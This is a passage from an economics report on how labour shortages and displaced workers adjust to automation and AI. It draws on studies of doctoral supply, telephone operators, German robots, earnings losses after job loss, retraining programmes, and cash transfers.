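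Economists who discussed the earlier version at a workshop doubted that it would work as well for people with doctorates, who train for longer. Students most need to know when demand will start to fall, but such turning points appear in the data only years later, so even students who look ahead can be wrong.

American biomedical research seems to fit the cobweb model better. Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to $28.1 billion in 2004. Demand for biomedical scientists grew, and their pay rose relative to other jobs open to biology and chemistry graduates. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that a 1% rise in scientists' current relative pay was associated with about 3.4% more new graduate students. These students finished their doctorates just as funding stalled. From 2006, universities generally awarded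 more doctorates each year than related occupations added jobs. Graduates spent longer in postdoctoral posts, and their relative starting pay fell.

Enrolment depended on NIH funding as well as pay. Each additional student place the NIH funded brought in about one more new student that year. Much of this money pays students to work in laboratories, so universities created training places to staff current projects, whether or not the students would find permanent jobs. Meanwhile, researchers from abroad met most of the extra demand for postdoctoral staff.

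Ryoo and Rosen's study is stronger evidence on how students form expectations, because it covers about 40 years of the engineering market, while Blume-Kohout and Clack had only twelve years of data covering a single boom. Blume-Kohout and Clack's results are more useful on training places. If a government wants more nurses, funding places directly may work faster than waiting for colleges to expand in response to higher pay, though it can produce too many graduates if demand falls.

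### Waiting for a new generation

If people already in work rarely change occupation, an occupation's workforce can grow only as fast as young people join it. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods in which new technology raised demand for certain American occupations. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for machinists, toolmakers and other factory workers. After 1980, information and communication technology raised demand for scientists, instructors and managers.

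They used census records of men aged 16 to 64. For the early period, they measured how many of each occupation's workers were in manufacturing, and for the later one, how many were in industries that spent heavily on ICT. They compared the growth of pay and employment over 40 years in the more and less exposed occupations.

| In the more exposed occupations | Manufacturing, from 1900 | ICT, from 1980 |
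|---|---|---|
| Relative employment | Rose within 20 years | Rose only after 2000 |
| Relative pay | Changed little | Rose quickly in the 1980s |
| Employment response of workers under 30 compared with older workers | 21% larger | 124% larger |

In the ICT period, Adão and colleagues found no significant movement of workers aged 30 or over into the exposed occupations. Nearly all the employment growth in those occupations came from younger people. Pay rose decades before employment did. Employers' slow adoption of computers would not explain this delay, because pay and employment would then have risen slowly together.

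Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks in the growing occupations matched the mix elsewhere in the economy. In 1900, many workers already did tasks similar to a machinist's. In 1980, the tasks in ICT-intensive occupations differed much more from what other workers did, so experienced workers would have had to learn a new kind of work to enter them.

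One alternative explanation, that moving between jobs was easier in 1900, seems unlikely because many people had to leave the countryside for a factory town and had little insurance against losing their income. German data are evidence against another, that computers favoured the young, because older and younger workers in similarly exposed occupations used computers and the internet about equally.

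Their model separates the two ways in which supply can grow:

a generation's supply = a × pay today + b × career pay expected on entry

Here supply and pay are both relative to other occupations. The parameter a measures how readily people of any age move when pay changes, and b measures how strongly pay affects what young people choose to learn. The model reproduces the ICT period when a is zero and the manufacturing period when a is higher. Fan estimates the response within a single year at 0.07, which is also close to zero.

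If a is zero and careers last 40 years, entering classes that are 40% larger than normal increase the workforce by only 10% after ten years and 20% after twenty. The slow response of older workers also keeps pay high for longer, which gives young people a stronger reason to enter, and the occupation may eventually grow a great deal.

The comparison covers only two periods and only men, and it assumes that the ranking of occupations by task was much the same in 1900 as in 1980. The census did not record income before 1940, so the evidence on early pay comes from manufacturing as a whole. Still, the ICT period suggests that adjustment could be slow for office workers displaced by AI if the remaining jobs need manual or interpersonal skills that they lack. Pay rose and workers came, as the market argument predicts, but ICT-intensive occupations took about twenty years to start growing faster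 than others.

### Workers who cannot afford to retrain

Some displaced workers would gain from retraining but cannot support themselves while they train. Suppose a claims handler loses her job and has $10,000 in savings. She needs $25,000 a year to live on and would earn nothing during a two-year nursing course, so she would have to borrow $40,000. As a nurse she would earn $15,000 a year more than in the shop job she could take today, enough to repay the loan in less than three years, ignoring interest. But a bank may not lend against her future wages, and without the loan she would take the shop job. Raising nurses' pay would not help her, because she would receive the money only after qualifying.

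In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) study an economy in which workers take time to change occupation and can borrow only a limited amount. They find that firms automate too quickly because firms ignore the income that displaced workers lose early in the transition, when those workers most need to borrow.

The government in Beraja and Zorzi's model can tax automation but cannot fully make up for the lack of credit. It would slow automation to improve efficiency, even if it had no wish to redistribute income. In a version with realistic numbers, they found that the best speed of automation was considerably slower than the one firms choose and raised welfare by 4%. Slowing automation still brought important gains when the government also provided generous social insurance.

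The model is about how fast firms should automate and does not measure how long a shortage lasts. A grant or a student loan would help the claims handler more directly than a tax on automation. If many displaced workers are in her position, grants and loans could bring in more nurses than the same sum spent on raising nurses' pay, as long as colleges had places for the extra students.

### A queue for retraining

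When many people lose their jobs at once, even those who can afford to retrain may have to wait. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this queue by comparing two speeds of automation with the same eventual amount. In the model, machines eventually take over 35% of work, a tenth of which is already automated at the start. The remaining automation displaces 31.5% of the workforce at either speed.

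Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. It rises from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. Job losses peak at 2.6% of the workforce per year on the slower path and 8.75% on the faster one.

The number of workers who complete the move to a new job each year is

M = Z × (1 − exp(−ρ × U ÷ Z))

- M is the number of displaced workers who retrain successfully and start new jobs each year.
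- U is the number still retraining, looking for work or waiting.
- Z is the largest number for whom the system can find new jobs in a year, given its teachers, training places and advisers.
- ρ (rho) is the rate at which each worker would finish if there were no queue.
- exp is the exponential function.

Levy Yeyati set ρ at 1.26 a year, so a worker takes about nine and a half months on average when there is no queue. The figure comes from records of displaced workers who trained under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, a US federal programme.

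When U is small, M is close to ρ × U, so each extra person who retrains raises the number who finish by almost one. When U is large, M approaches Z, and further arrivals only lengthen the queue. The table applies the formula to a workforce of one million and a retraining capacity of 26,250 people a year.

| Workers in the queue, U | Workers who finish per year, M | Average time to finish at that rate |
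|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,600 | 11 months |
| 20,000 | 16,200 | 15 months |
| 50,000 | 23,900 | 25 months |
| 100,000 | 26,000 | 46 months |

When the queue doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 workers, only about 2,100 more finish each year, and each worker takes almost twice as long.

### When waiting leads to exit

A long wait can persuade a worker to leave the labour force. In the model, chances to do so, such as early retirement or disability insurance, come at random about once every three and a half years. The value of such a chance, d, combines the payments and free time it brings with the trouble of applying. The worker compares d with V, the value of staying in the queue, and leaves if d is at least as large. The exit rate is

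exit rate = χ × share of chances with d at least as large as V

where χ (chi) is how often the chances come, 0.293 times a year. V falls when she expects a longer wait, so more of the chances become worth taking.

V also falls when pay in new jobs falls. In the model, this happens as displaced workers move into the sector that hires them, which starts with 65% of the workforce. If another 10% of the workforce moves in, pay there drops by about 9%. On the faster path, workers arrive closer together, so pay initially falls more quickly.

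Levy Yeyati set how strongly exit responds to V using evidence on Americans who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks between 2007 and 2011. Each month, 9.3% of them stopped looking for work. Ten more weeks of unemployment benefit reduced that share by about half a percentage point. This suggests that people are less likely to leave when staying is worth more to them, but Levy Yeyati had to assume how many of these exits were lasting.

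In Levy Yeyati's model, shortening adoption from 14.6 years to 4.4 raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8.0% to 26.0%, or from 2.5% to 8.2% of the whole workforce. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the slower path would match a benchmark from a 2024 survey of displaced workers, so the 8.0% is not a prediction. Among those aged 55 to 67 in the survey, the exit rate was already 18%.

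The results depend heavily on Z, the limit on how many displaced workers can successfully move to new jobs each year. Nobody knows its true value. In the main scenario, Levy Yeyati assumes 2.625% of the workforce a year, equal to peak displacement on the slower path. Halving Z raises exit from 24.4% to 45.3%. In a US labour force of about 170 million, the main scenario would mean up to 4.5 million successful moves a year. The federal programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but Z also includes people who find new jobs by other routes.

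Firms have little reason to consider how displacing a worker lengthens the wait for others. In the main scenario, when one more worker is displaced at the peak of the slower path, other displaced workers lose the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings in total, because they wait longer and some of them give up. If that worker is displaced five years later, the loss is 0.46 years. A firm that paid for its own workers' losses but not for these could still automate too early.

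Faster automation also brings productivity gains sooner. The faster path would be worthwhile only if the remaining automation raised labour productivity by at least 7.2% in total, after allowing for the value of time not worked. If retraining capacity grew by 5% a year, this threshold would fall to 6.5%.

The model does not begin with a labour shortage in the sector that takes on displaced workers. If automation also raised demand there, as in Baumol's example of goods and care, pay would fall less or even rise, and more people would stay in the queue instead of leaving the labour force. But higher pay would not by itself add teachers or training places, so still no more than Z people could start new jobs each year.

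## What displaced workers did after earlier waves of automation

When machines or foreign competitors took over people's jobs, many experienced workers did not move into growing occupations. Some stopped working, and those who found other jobs often earned much less than before. Young people starting their careers filled many of the jobs in the growing occupations.

New entrants can also end a labour shortage, but more slowly than displaced workers could. Suppose machines take over an occupation of 1,000 people whose careers last 40 years. If all 1,000 move into nursing, hospitals gain 1,000 nurses once they have trained. If none do, and only the young people who would have joined the old occupation become nurses, hospitals gain about 25 a year, or 250 after a decade.

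### Telephone operators who lost their jobs

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network, which let callers dial for themselves.

AT&T switched to dialling one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities that had switched with those that had not. They studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They traced individual operators from the 1920 or 1930 census to the one ten years later, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow women who changed their names when they married. They also compared the operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances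 from the same neighbourhood.

The table gives the effect of dialling on what operators were doing ten years later, in percentage points.

| Age at first census | Still an operator in the telephone industry | In another telephone industry job | Operator in another industry | Working at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −4.1 |
| 21–25 | −7.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 | −2.6 |
| 26 and over | −13.9 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −6.6 |

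The oldest group lost the most jobs, because more of these women would otherwise have stayed. Women who were no longer working at all account for about half of the 13.9-point loss. Those who found other jobs in the telephone industry or ran switchboards for other employers account for another 2.5 points, and those who moved into a different kind of work account for about 5 points, or roughly a third. The estimates for younger women are less certain. For those aged 16 to 20, the fall in employment shrinks to 2.8 points and is no longer statistically significant when Feigenbaum and Gross compare each operator only with her own matched group.

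Most women at the time left paid work within a few years anyway. Ten years later, 41% of the operators and comparison women were working. Dialling might have pushed more people out of work if it had replaced workers who expected to stay until retirement.

Operators who kept working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry and 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Older operators were also more likely to move away from cities that had switched.

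Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, which surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including 10 in shops, 8 in offices and 7 on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed first and now earned less.

### The young women who never became operators

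Dialling reduced the number of young women working as telephone operators by 50% to 80%. Staff turnover had been high, so the lost jobs might otherwise have been the first jobs of as many as 10% to 15% of young women in some age groups.

Yet young women were about as likely to have a job after their city switched as before. Feigenbaum and Gross studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group telephone companies mostly hired from. The share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The second estimate is imprecise, and its likely range only just excludes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs.

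Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points. Increases of 0.81 points in restaurant work, 0.52 in typing and secretarial work, and 0.17 in beauty parlour work or operating office machines offset almost all of that fall. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, at similar pay to operators. Teenagers more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations they entered fell by about 2%.

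Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed any in their city before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some lawyers and doctors had long wanted a stenographer but could not compete with the telephone company for young women. If they are right, automation eased a shortage of office staff, and new entrants filled the posts much as the market argument predicts. Young women's pay did not fall measurably, although the data are too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of 10%.

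Teaching, nursing, factory work and domestic service did not grow significantly after the switch. This suggests that when one entry-level job disappears, young people tend to choose other jobs they can start quickly, which adds few workers to occupations that require long training. Feigenbaum and Gross did not examine whether hospitals were short of nurses, so the finding does not show that the market failed to correct a nursing shortage.

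The outcome also depended on the local economy. In the cities that suffered most in the early years of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the switch. Other employers can hire displaced workers only if they have enough customers to need more staff.

### German factories that stopped hiring

German factories installed many industrial robots between 1994 and 2014. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compares local labour markets that were more and less exposed to robots because of their mix of industries. An earlier version, *German Robots* (2017), estimates that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or roughly 275,000 in total, which is almost 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period. Service employers added enough jobs to offset the whole loss.

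Most of the change in these totals came from factories hiring fewer young people, who found work elsewhere, rather than from factory workers moving into services. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Those workers usually stayed with their employers, and many switched occupations. Dauth and colleagues mention the cost of dismissing workers under German law as one reason firms retrained their staff.

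Because existing workers stayed in the factory, they avoided the losses that the American operators suffered, but hospitals and building firms could not recruit them. If German hospitals had needed thousands of nurses quickly, robots would have freed few experienced workers to fill the posts.

In areas of Germany with more robots, young people also turned away from vocational training and towards universities. This shift helps if teachers or engineers are scarce. But Germans usually learn trades such as plumbing and electrical installation through vocational training, so it could worsen a shortage of tradespeople.

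Age seems to have mattered in Denmark too. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research by the economist Anders Humlum, who found that the harm from industrial robots fell mainly on older workers who lost their jobs.

### What experienced workers earned afterwards

The best-known study of what happens to workers after mass layoffs is *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which covers Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. The workers lost their jobs for many reasons, including recession and foreign competition, so the study measures the cost of displacement in general. It used the state's earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to follow 6,435 people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left when that employer was shrinking by 30% or more. It compared their earnings with those of people who kept their jobs throughout.

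The displaced workers' earnings began to fall behind three years before they lost their jobs, and stopped catching up about three years afterwards. Five years after the job loss, they were earning about $6,600 a year less than they otherwise would have, or about a quarter of their 1979 earnings. Nearly all had found stable work within eighteen months, so most of the loss came from lower pay in their new jobs rather than unemployment.

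The loss depended heavily on where people found new work. The table gives it for the fifth year, as a percentage of 1979 earnings.

| New job | Former manufacturing workers | Former workers in other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| In the same detailed industry | 17% | 21% |
| In another industry in the same sector | 19% | 26% |
| In the other sector | 38% | 31% |

Workers who moved from a factory into services, as the market argument often requires, had earnings losses twice as large as those who moved to another factory. They may have been the workers no other factory would hire, so the move itself may not have caused the whole difference. Still, suppose a worker who used to earn $25,000 in a factory can get $15,500 in a care home. Even if the home raises pay by 10%, she would earn almost $8,000 less than before. She may take the job if it is the best available, but she has a strong reason to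 look for factory work first.

These figures leave out the people who matter most to whether displaced workers remain available. About a quarter of the experienced workers who left shrinking firms never appeared in Pennsylvania's earnings records again. Some had moved to another state or become self-employed, and others were probably out of work. Jacobson and colleagues excluded all of them because they couldn't distinguish these groups in the records. Counting them as having no earnings would have increased the average loss by about 15 percentage points.

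Among people who returned to work, age made little difference to earnings losses. Those born in the 1930s lost 26% of their earlier earnings, and those born in the 1950s lost 32%. The apparent conflict with the evidence on telephone operators may arise because the two studies measured different things. Age may strongly affect whether displaced workers take another job but have less effect on what they earn if they do. The Pennsylvania study also doesn't cover the oldest workers, because it excluded everyone born before 1930 to avoid complications from early retirement.

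### Lost skills

A displaced worker can look for the same kind of job elsewhere, but may no longer qualify if the occupation now requires different skills. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2017 to measure how much demand for computer and software skills had grown in each occupation, and combined this with a national survey of displaced workers.

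Workers from the occupations that had changed fastest lost the most. According to a summary from the Stone Centre at UCL, people who left those occupations account for this result. In Braxton and Taska's explanation, a displaced worker who lacks the new skills moves to an occupation where her old skills are still useful but earn less. For example, a bookkeeper who never learned the new accounting software might become a shop cashier. She has changed occupations, as the market argument requires, but her new one needs no new skills and may already have plenty of workers.

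The measure covers occupations that survived with new requirements. It is less informative about jobs that machines took over completely, such as connecting telephone calls, which workers could not have kept by learning new skills.

Other American research links large losses to a change of occupation. Huckfeldt found that people who changed occupation after losing a job initially lost more than twice as much of their earnings as those who stayed in the same occupation. Bana found that people displaced from shrinking occupations were out of work for longer and earned less once they found a job.

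An occupation can grow while people already in it lose earnings. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate inventions that replace labour from those that make it more useful. Inventions that replace labour were followed by lower earnings and more job losses for workers of every kind. Inventions that make labour more useful raised total employment in the affected occupations, but older and highly paid workers there tended to lose earnings. The new jobs therefore probably went largely to people who joined later with newer skills.

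### Lost employers

Some of the pay that displaced workers lose is unrelated to their skills. One employer may pay more than another for the same worker, a difference economists call an establishment premium. In *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change*, Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2025) measured these premiums in Germany from records of people who changed employers. In 1988, manufacturers paid about 15% more for the same worker than employers in services such as shops, hotels and logistics. By 2007 the difference had grown to 19%.

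Helm and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1988 and 2007 with similar workers who did not. They looked separately at the third of workers with the lowest earning power, regardless of employer. When manufacturers laid off these workers in the late 1980s, their wages three years later were less than 5% lower than they would have been without the layoff. For those laid off in the mid-2000s, the loss was nearly 15%. Losses changed much less for workers with high earning power.

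Lost premiums explain more than two thirds of this increase. As factory jobs became scarcer, low-wage workers increasingly had to take jobs in shops, hotels and warehouses. They were also less likely to find any job. The increase was similar for women and men, and women made up 53% of the low-wage workers in manufacturing.

Retraining cannot restore a lost wage premium, because the worker is as skilled as before. In this respect the evidence is more favourable to the market argument than it first appears. If a factory worker turns down a care job because it pays less for the same ability, higher pay removes the obstacle directly, whereas a worker who lacks the skills must train before higher pay can help.

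Displaced workers seem to do much better when they can keep their occupation. Boddin and Kroeger (2022), in *Structural Change Revisited*, calculated that new manufacturing jobs in service industries made up for about 52% of the manufacturing jobs that German manufacturers cut between 1975 and 2017. A machinist might leave a car plant for a repair company. Displaced workers who moved to service industries but kept their occupation did not do significantly worse. Automation threatens this option when it replaces the occupation itself, because the repair company will buy the same machine.

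### Places that lost their factories

Local conditions also affect how much displaced workers lose. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, when unemployment in western Pennsylvania was above 10%, had losses five years later equal to 34% of their former earnings. For workers displaced in Philadelphia in 1985, where jobs were much easier to find, the loss was still 19%.

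*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used American employment records from 2000 to 2019 to follow both workers and places as Chinese imports grew. After 2010, the areas most exposed to Chinese competition more than regained the jobs they had lost, although the share of residents in work stayed low and manufacturing continued to shrink. The recovery came mainly from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Immigrants, women and graduates also took many of the new jobs, often in health care, education, shops and restaurants. Displaced factory workers did not leave for better places in large numbers, and migration into and out of the exposed areas fell.

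Hospitals and schools in these areas found staff, so in one sense the market worked, but it took more than a decade and the staff came largely from a new generation.

Import competition is an imperfect guide to automation. When a factory loses its customers to a foreign rival, it may close, and everyone from the machinists to the bookkeepers loses their job. A factory that buys robots keeps its customers and may have other work for its staff, as in Germany. Chinese imports also hit a limited number of manufacturing towns hard, whereas customer service representatives and office clerks work almost everywhere. Towns may therefore recover from office automation more easily than they did from imports.

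Automation could be worse for individual workers than a factory closure. A bookkeeper who loses her job because a furniture factory closes can keep the books for a hospital. But if software takes over bookkeeping, the hospital will not need her either, and moving to another city will not help.

### Whether retraining brought people back

Early American retraining programmes did little for displaced workers. Jacobson and colleagues describe an experiment in New Jersey with people over 25 who had worked for the same employer for at least three years and had no set date for returning to that job. Officials required a random group to attend a two-week job-search workshop, then randomly referred some of them for retraining. The workshop raised earnings by about $450 over a year. Referral for retraining added no significant gain, although training cost at least $2,300 per person and job-search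 help cost a few hundred dollars.

The programmes may simply have been too small. Jacobson and colleagues calculated what it would cost to make up a permanent loss of $6,000 a year, if training earned a generous return of 12% a year:

cost of training = $6,000 ÷ 0.12 = $50,000

That would pay for two years of full-time study, including the wages the student gave up. Typical programmes at the time lasted a few months and cost a few thousand dollars. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that a two- or three-year nursing course would fail, and many jobs that are short of workers require training closer to that length.

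Recent results are much better. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the federal programme mentioned earlier. The revised version covers 1.9 million training periods between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. They counted a worker as exposed to AI if AI could potentially do many of the tasks in her old occupation. The most common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

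Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to people moving into less exposed work. Training for more exposed work raised earnings less. In the first version of the study, whose abstract Marginal Revolution (2025) quotes, exposed workers who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who took more general training.

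This is the most encouraging evidence that displaced workers can move into the work that remains. The first version also found that most of the gains came in the years when employers had the most trouble finding staff. Employers short of workers may be more willing to hire someone with a new certificate and no experience, so a shortage could make retraining more effective as well as more necessary.

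Unlike in New Jersey, however, nobody assigned these people to training at random. Trainees may have been more determined than people who only wanted help with a job search, or caseworkers may have chosen those with the best prospects. The comparison also includes only people who came to the programme, so it cannot show how many others stopped looking for work without asking for help, as many of the older telephone operators may have done.

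Workers exposed to AI may be better able to cope with losing their jobs than the factory workers of the 1980s were. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 300 occupations by their workers' capacity to adapt to job loss. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations with an above-average capacity to adapt, and the other 10.8 million are not. These ratings predict who could change jobs but don't record what anyone did. The training study tracks actual job changes, but although its trainees came from occupations that AI could affect, most of them probably lost their jobs for other reasons.

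## Whether people with other income return to work

Automation can make some people rich enough to stop working. A nurse might live on savings, shares in companies that profit from AI, or a public payment funded by taxes on those companies. Unlike displaced workers who give up because the queue for retraining is too long, she could get a hospital job immediately. Hospitals can offer higher pay, but this will bring her back only if she still wants more money.

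### How other income affects working hours

Other income raises the nurse's reservation wage, the lowest pay she will accept, through the income effect. The first $500 a week pays for food and rent, but the next $500 buys things she could more easily do without, so she may prefer free time to earning it.

A pay rise has an income effect too, but its substitution effect works in the opposite direction. If the nurse's pay rises from $25 an hour to $50, she can earn her old income in half the time, which gives her a reason to work less. But she also has a reason to work more, because each hour off now costs her $50 in lost pay instead of $25.

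A simple model shows how the two effects balance. Suppose the nurse values consumption and free time equally, and her wellbeing is

ln(consumption) + ln(free time)

The logarithms mean that an extra dollar or hour matters less to her the more she already has. Let L be the share of her available time that she works, w what she would earn by working all of it, and y her other income. Her consumption is then w × L + y and her free time is 1 − L. She works up to the point where the pay for a little more work is worth exactly as much to her as the free time she would lose:

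w ÷ (w × L + y) = 1 ÷ (1 − L)

Solving for L gives

L = ½ × (1 − y ÷ w)

If y is at least as large as w, she does not work. The table assumes she has 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time.

| Pay per hour | Other income per week | Share of time worked, L | Hours worked per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0 | 0.5 | 40 |
| $50 | $0 | 0.5 | 40 |
| $25 | $1,000 | 0.25 | 20 |
| $50 | $1,000 | 0.375 | 30 |
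| $50 | $2,000 | 0.25 | 20 |
| $25 | $2,000 | 0 | 0 |

If she has no other income, the two effects cancel and she works 40 hours a week whatever her pay. With $1,000 a week from other sources, she works 20 hours at $25 an hour, and doubling her pay raises that to 30. If her other income doubles at the same time, she still works 20 hours.

The hospital would have to pay her $125 an hour to work 36 hours, and no wage would bring her back to 40.

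Hours depend only on the ratio of other income to pay, so people work more only if their pay grows faster than their other income. Suppose the nurse starts at 20 hours a week, and her pay grows by 3% a year and her other income by 5%. After ten years she works about 16 hours, and after 36 years she stops working, although her pay has nearly tripled.

### Whether pay can outgrow other income

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* argues that AI will probably not make workers poorer even if labour's share of national income collapses, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money. But people may still work less even if their living standards don't fall.

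To see why, suppose everyone in the model owns an equal part of the economy's machines and spends the income from them. Labour's share of income, s, is then L ÷ (1 − L), which means that

L = s ÷ (1 + s)

People work 30 hours a week when labour receives 60% of income, and 18.5 hours when its share falls to 30%. If output per person quadruples over the same period, total labour income doubles and hourly pay more than triples, but hours still fall by over a third.

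A small part of the population owns most shares and other capital. If that continues, most nurses and electricians will have little income from machines and will still need their wages. The owners may stop working, but there are few of them. Governments could spread the income much more widely through public payments, so the fifth assumption of the market argument, that people with other income still want the pay, depends heavily on policy. It also depends on how automation proceeds. In the Jones and Tonetti simulation where labour's share rises to 100%, other income would become negligible compared with pay, and people would return to work.

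### What lottery winners and recipients of cash did

Researchers cannot easily measure the income effect by comparing rich people with poor ones, because people often become rich by working hard. Lotteries avoid this problem. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues) compares Swedish lottery winners from 1986 to 2010 who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses tax records to follow winners of American state lotteries from 1999 to 2016.

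Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) instead ran an experiment, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly assigned 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas to receive $1,000 a month with no conditions from November 2020 to October 2023, and 2,000 others to a control group that received $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low incomes, so the larger payment raised average household income by about 40%. OpenAI funded $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Its co-founder Sam Altman believes that people may need a basic income as AI replaces them at work.

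| | Employment | Hours per week | Fall in earnings per extra $1 of other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries, prize of about $140,000 | −2.0 points | −1.3 | 4 to 17 cents over a lifetime, after tax |
| American lotteries | Fell | Not in tax records | 50 cents per household |
| Illinois and Texas, $1,000 a month | −4.1 points | −1.3 | 28 cents per household |

In the model, each extra dollar of other income reduces earnings by 50 cents, as long as the person still works. The American lottery winners reduced their earnings by close to this amount, but the other two groups reduced theirs by less. Golosov and colleagues found that European responses are smaller than American ones even when measured in comparable ways, so evidence from a country is the best guide to what its own workers will do.

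At these rates, most people would keep working. A household that earns $60,000 and receives $12,000 a year from other sources would earn $6,000 less at the American lottery rate, or about $3,400 less at the rate in the experiment. But a 6% to 10% loss of working hours would still be large for an occupation that is already short of workers.

For every $100 of extra wealth, American households in the top quarter of incomes reduced their yearly earnings by $3.10, and those in the bottom quarter by $1.30. Extra wealth may therefore reduce surgeons' working time more than care assistants'.

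The Swedish winners were no more likely than others to change occupation, employer or industry, and shorter hours explain about four fifths of the fall in their wage earnings. This suggests that people who gain wealth mostly stay in the same job and work less. If they left unpleasant jobs for pleasant ones instead, home care might lose far more staff than office work.

Cesarini and colleagues also used their results to estimate how people's hours respond to a permanent rise in pay, and found an average response close to zero. The much larger supply elasticities for single occupations are consistent with this, because an occupation can attract workers from others. But if wealth reduces working hours throughout the economy, raising pay everywhere would do little to restore them.

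### What the American experiment shows about reservation wages

If the payments raised the lowest wage people would accept, those without a job should have waited longer and accepted only better offers. The average period without work was 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months longer among those who received the large payment. Recipients were also more likely to apply for jobs, but seemed to send fewer applications. Yet the jobs they took were no better, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a rise in average pay of more than 58 cents an hour. People apparently used the money to search more slowly rather than to hold out for higher wages.

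Other adults in the household also worked less. Participants and their partners together reduced their work by 2.5 hours a week, so a study that followed only the recipients would miss about half the effect. People spent the extra time mainly on leisure, with no significant increase in qualifications that might have helped them enter scarce occupations later.

The effect grew over the three years, but recipients began to catch up with the control group towards the end. They also searched harder for work in the final year, when the payments were about to stop. After the payments ended, the difference in employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This gives the market argument some support, since people who had worked less for up to three years could apparently return. But they returned because they were losing the other income rather than because employers offered them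 more pay.

Smaller experiments had different results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Across all 122 pilots, recipients got about $12,000 each in total, compared with $36,000 in Illinois and Texas, so most of the pilots tested the effect of much less extra income.

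The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and concludes from over 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. A little money may help someone pay for childcare or repair the car she needs to get to work. However, the review combines randomised studies with non-randomised ones and participants' own accounts. Many of these pilots took place as the economy recovered from the pandemic, when people who received nothing were also finding jobs.

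Estimates also depend on how researchers measure work. In the Illinois and Texas experiment, employment fell by 2.3 points according to surveys but by 6.6 points according to the records employers send to state agencies. The study's preferred estimate, 4.1 points, combines the two. The records miss some casual and contract work, but pilots that rely on surveys alone may underestimate how many people stop working.

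### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Joe Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts it at around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for the average household. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. They found no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

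Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaskans spent the money locally and that shops and restaurants then hired more people. Employment did better in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, which supports this explanation.

If the explanation is right, the result is less reassuring about shortages than about jobs. Suppose the dividend made people want to work 2% less and employers want 2% more workers, with supply and demand elasticities of 1. By the earlier formula, pay would have to rise by 2% to close the gap, and employment would not change. Where the government sets pay and does not raise it, employment would fall by 2% and employers would be short of about 4% of their workforce.

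### What an hour off is worth

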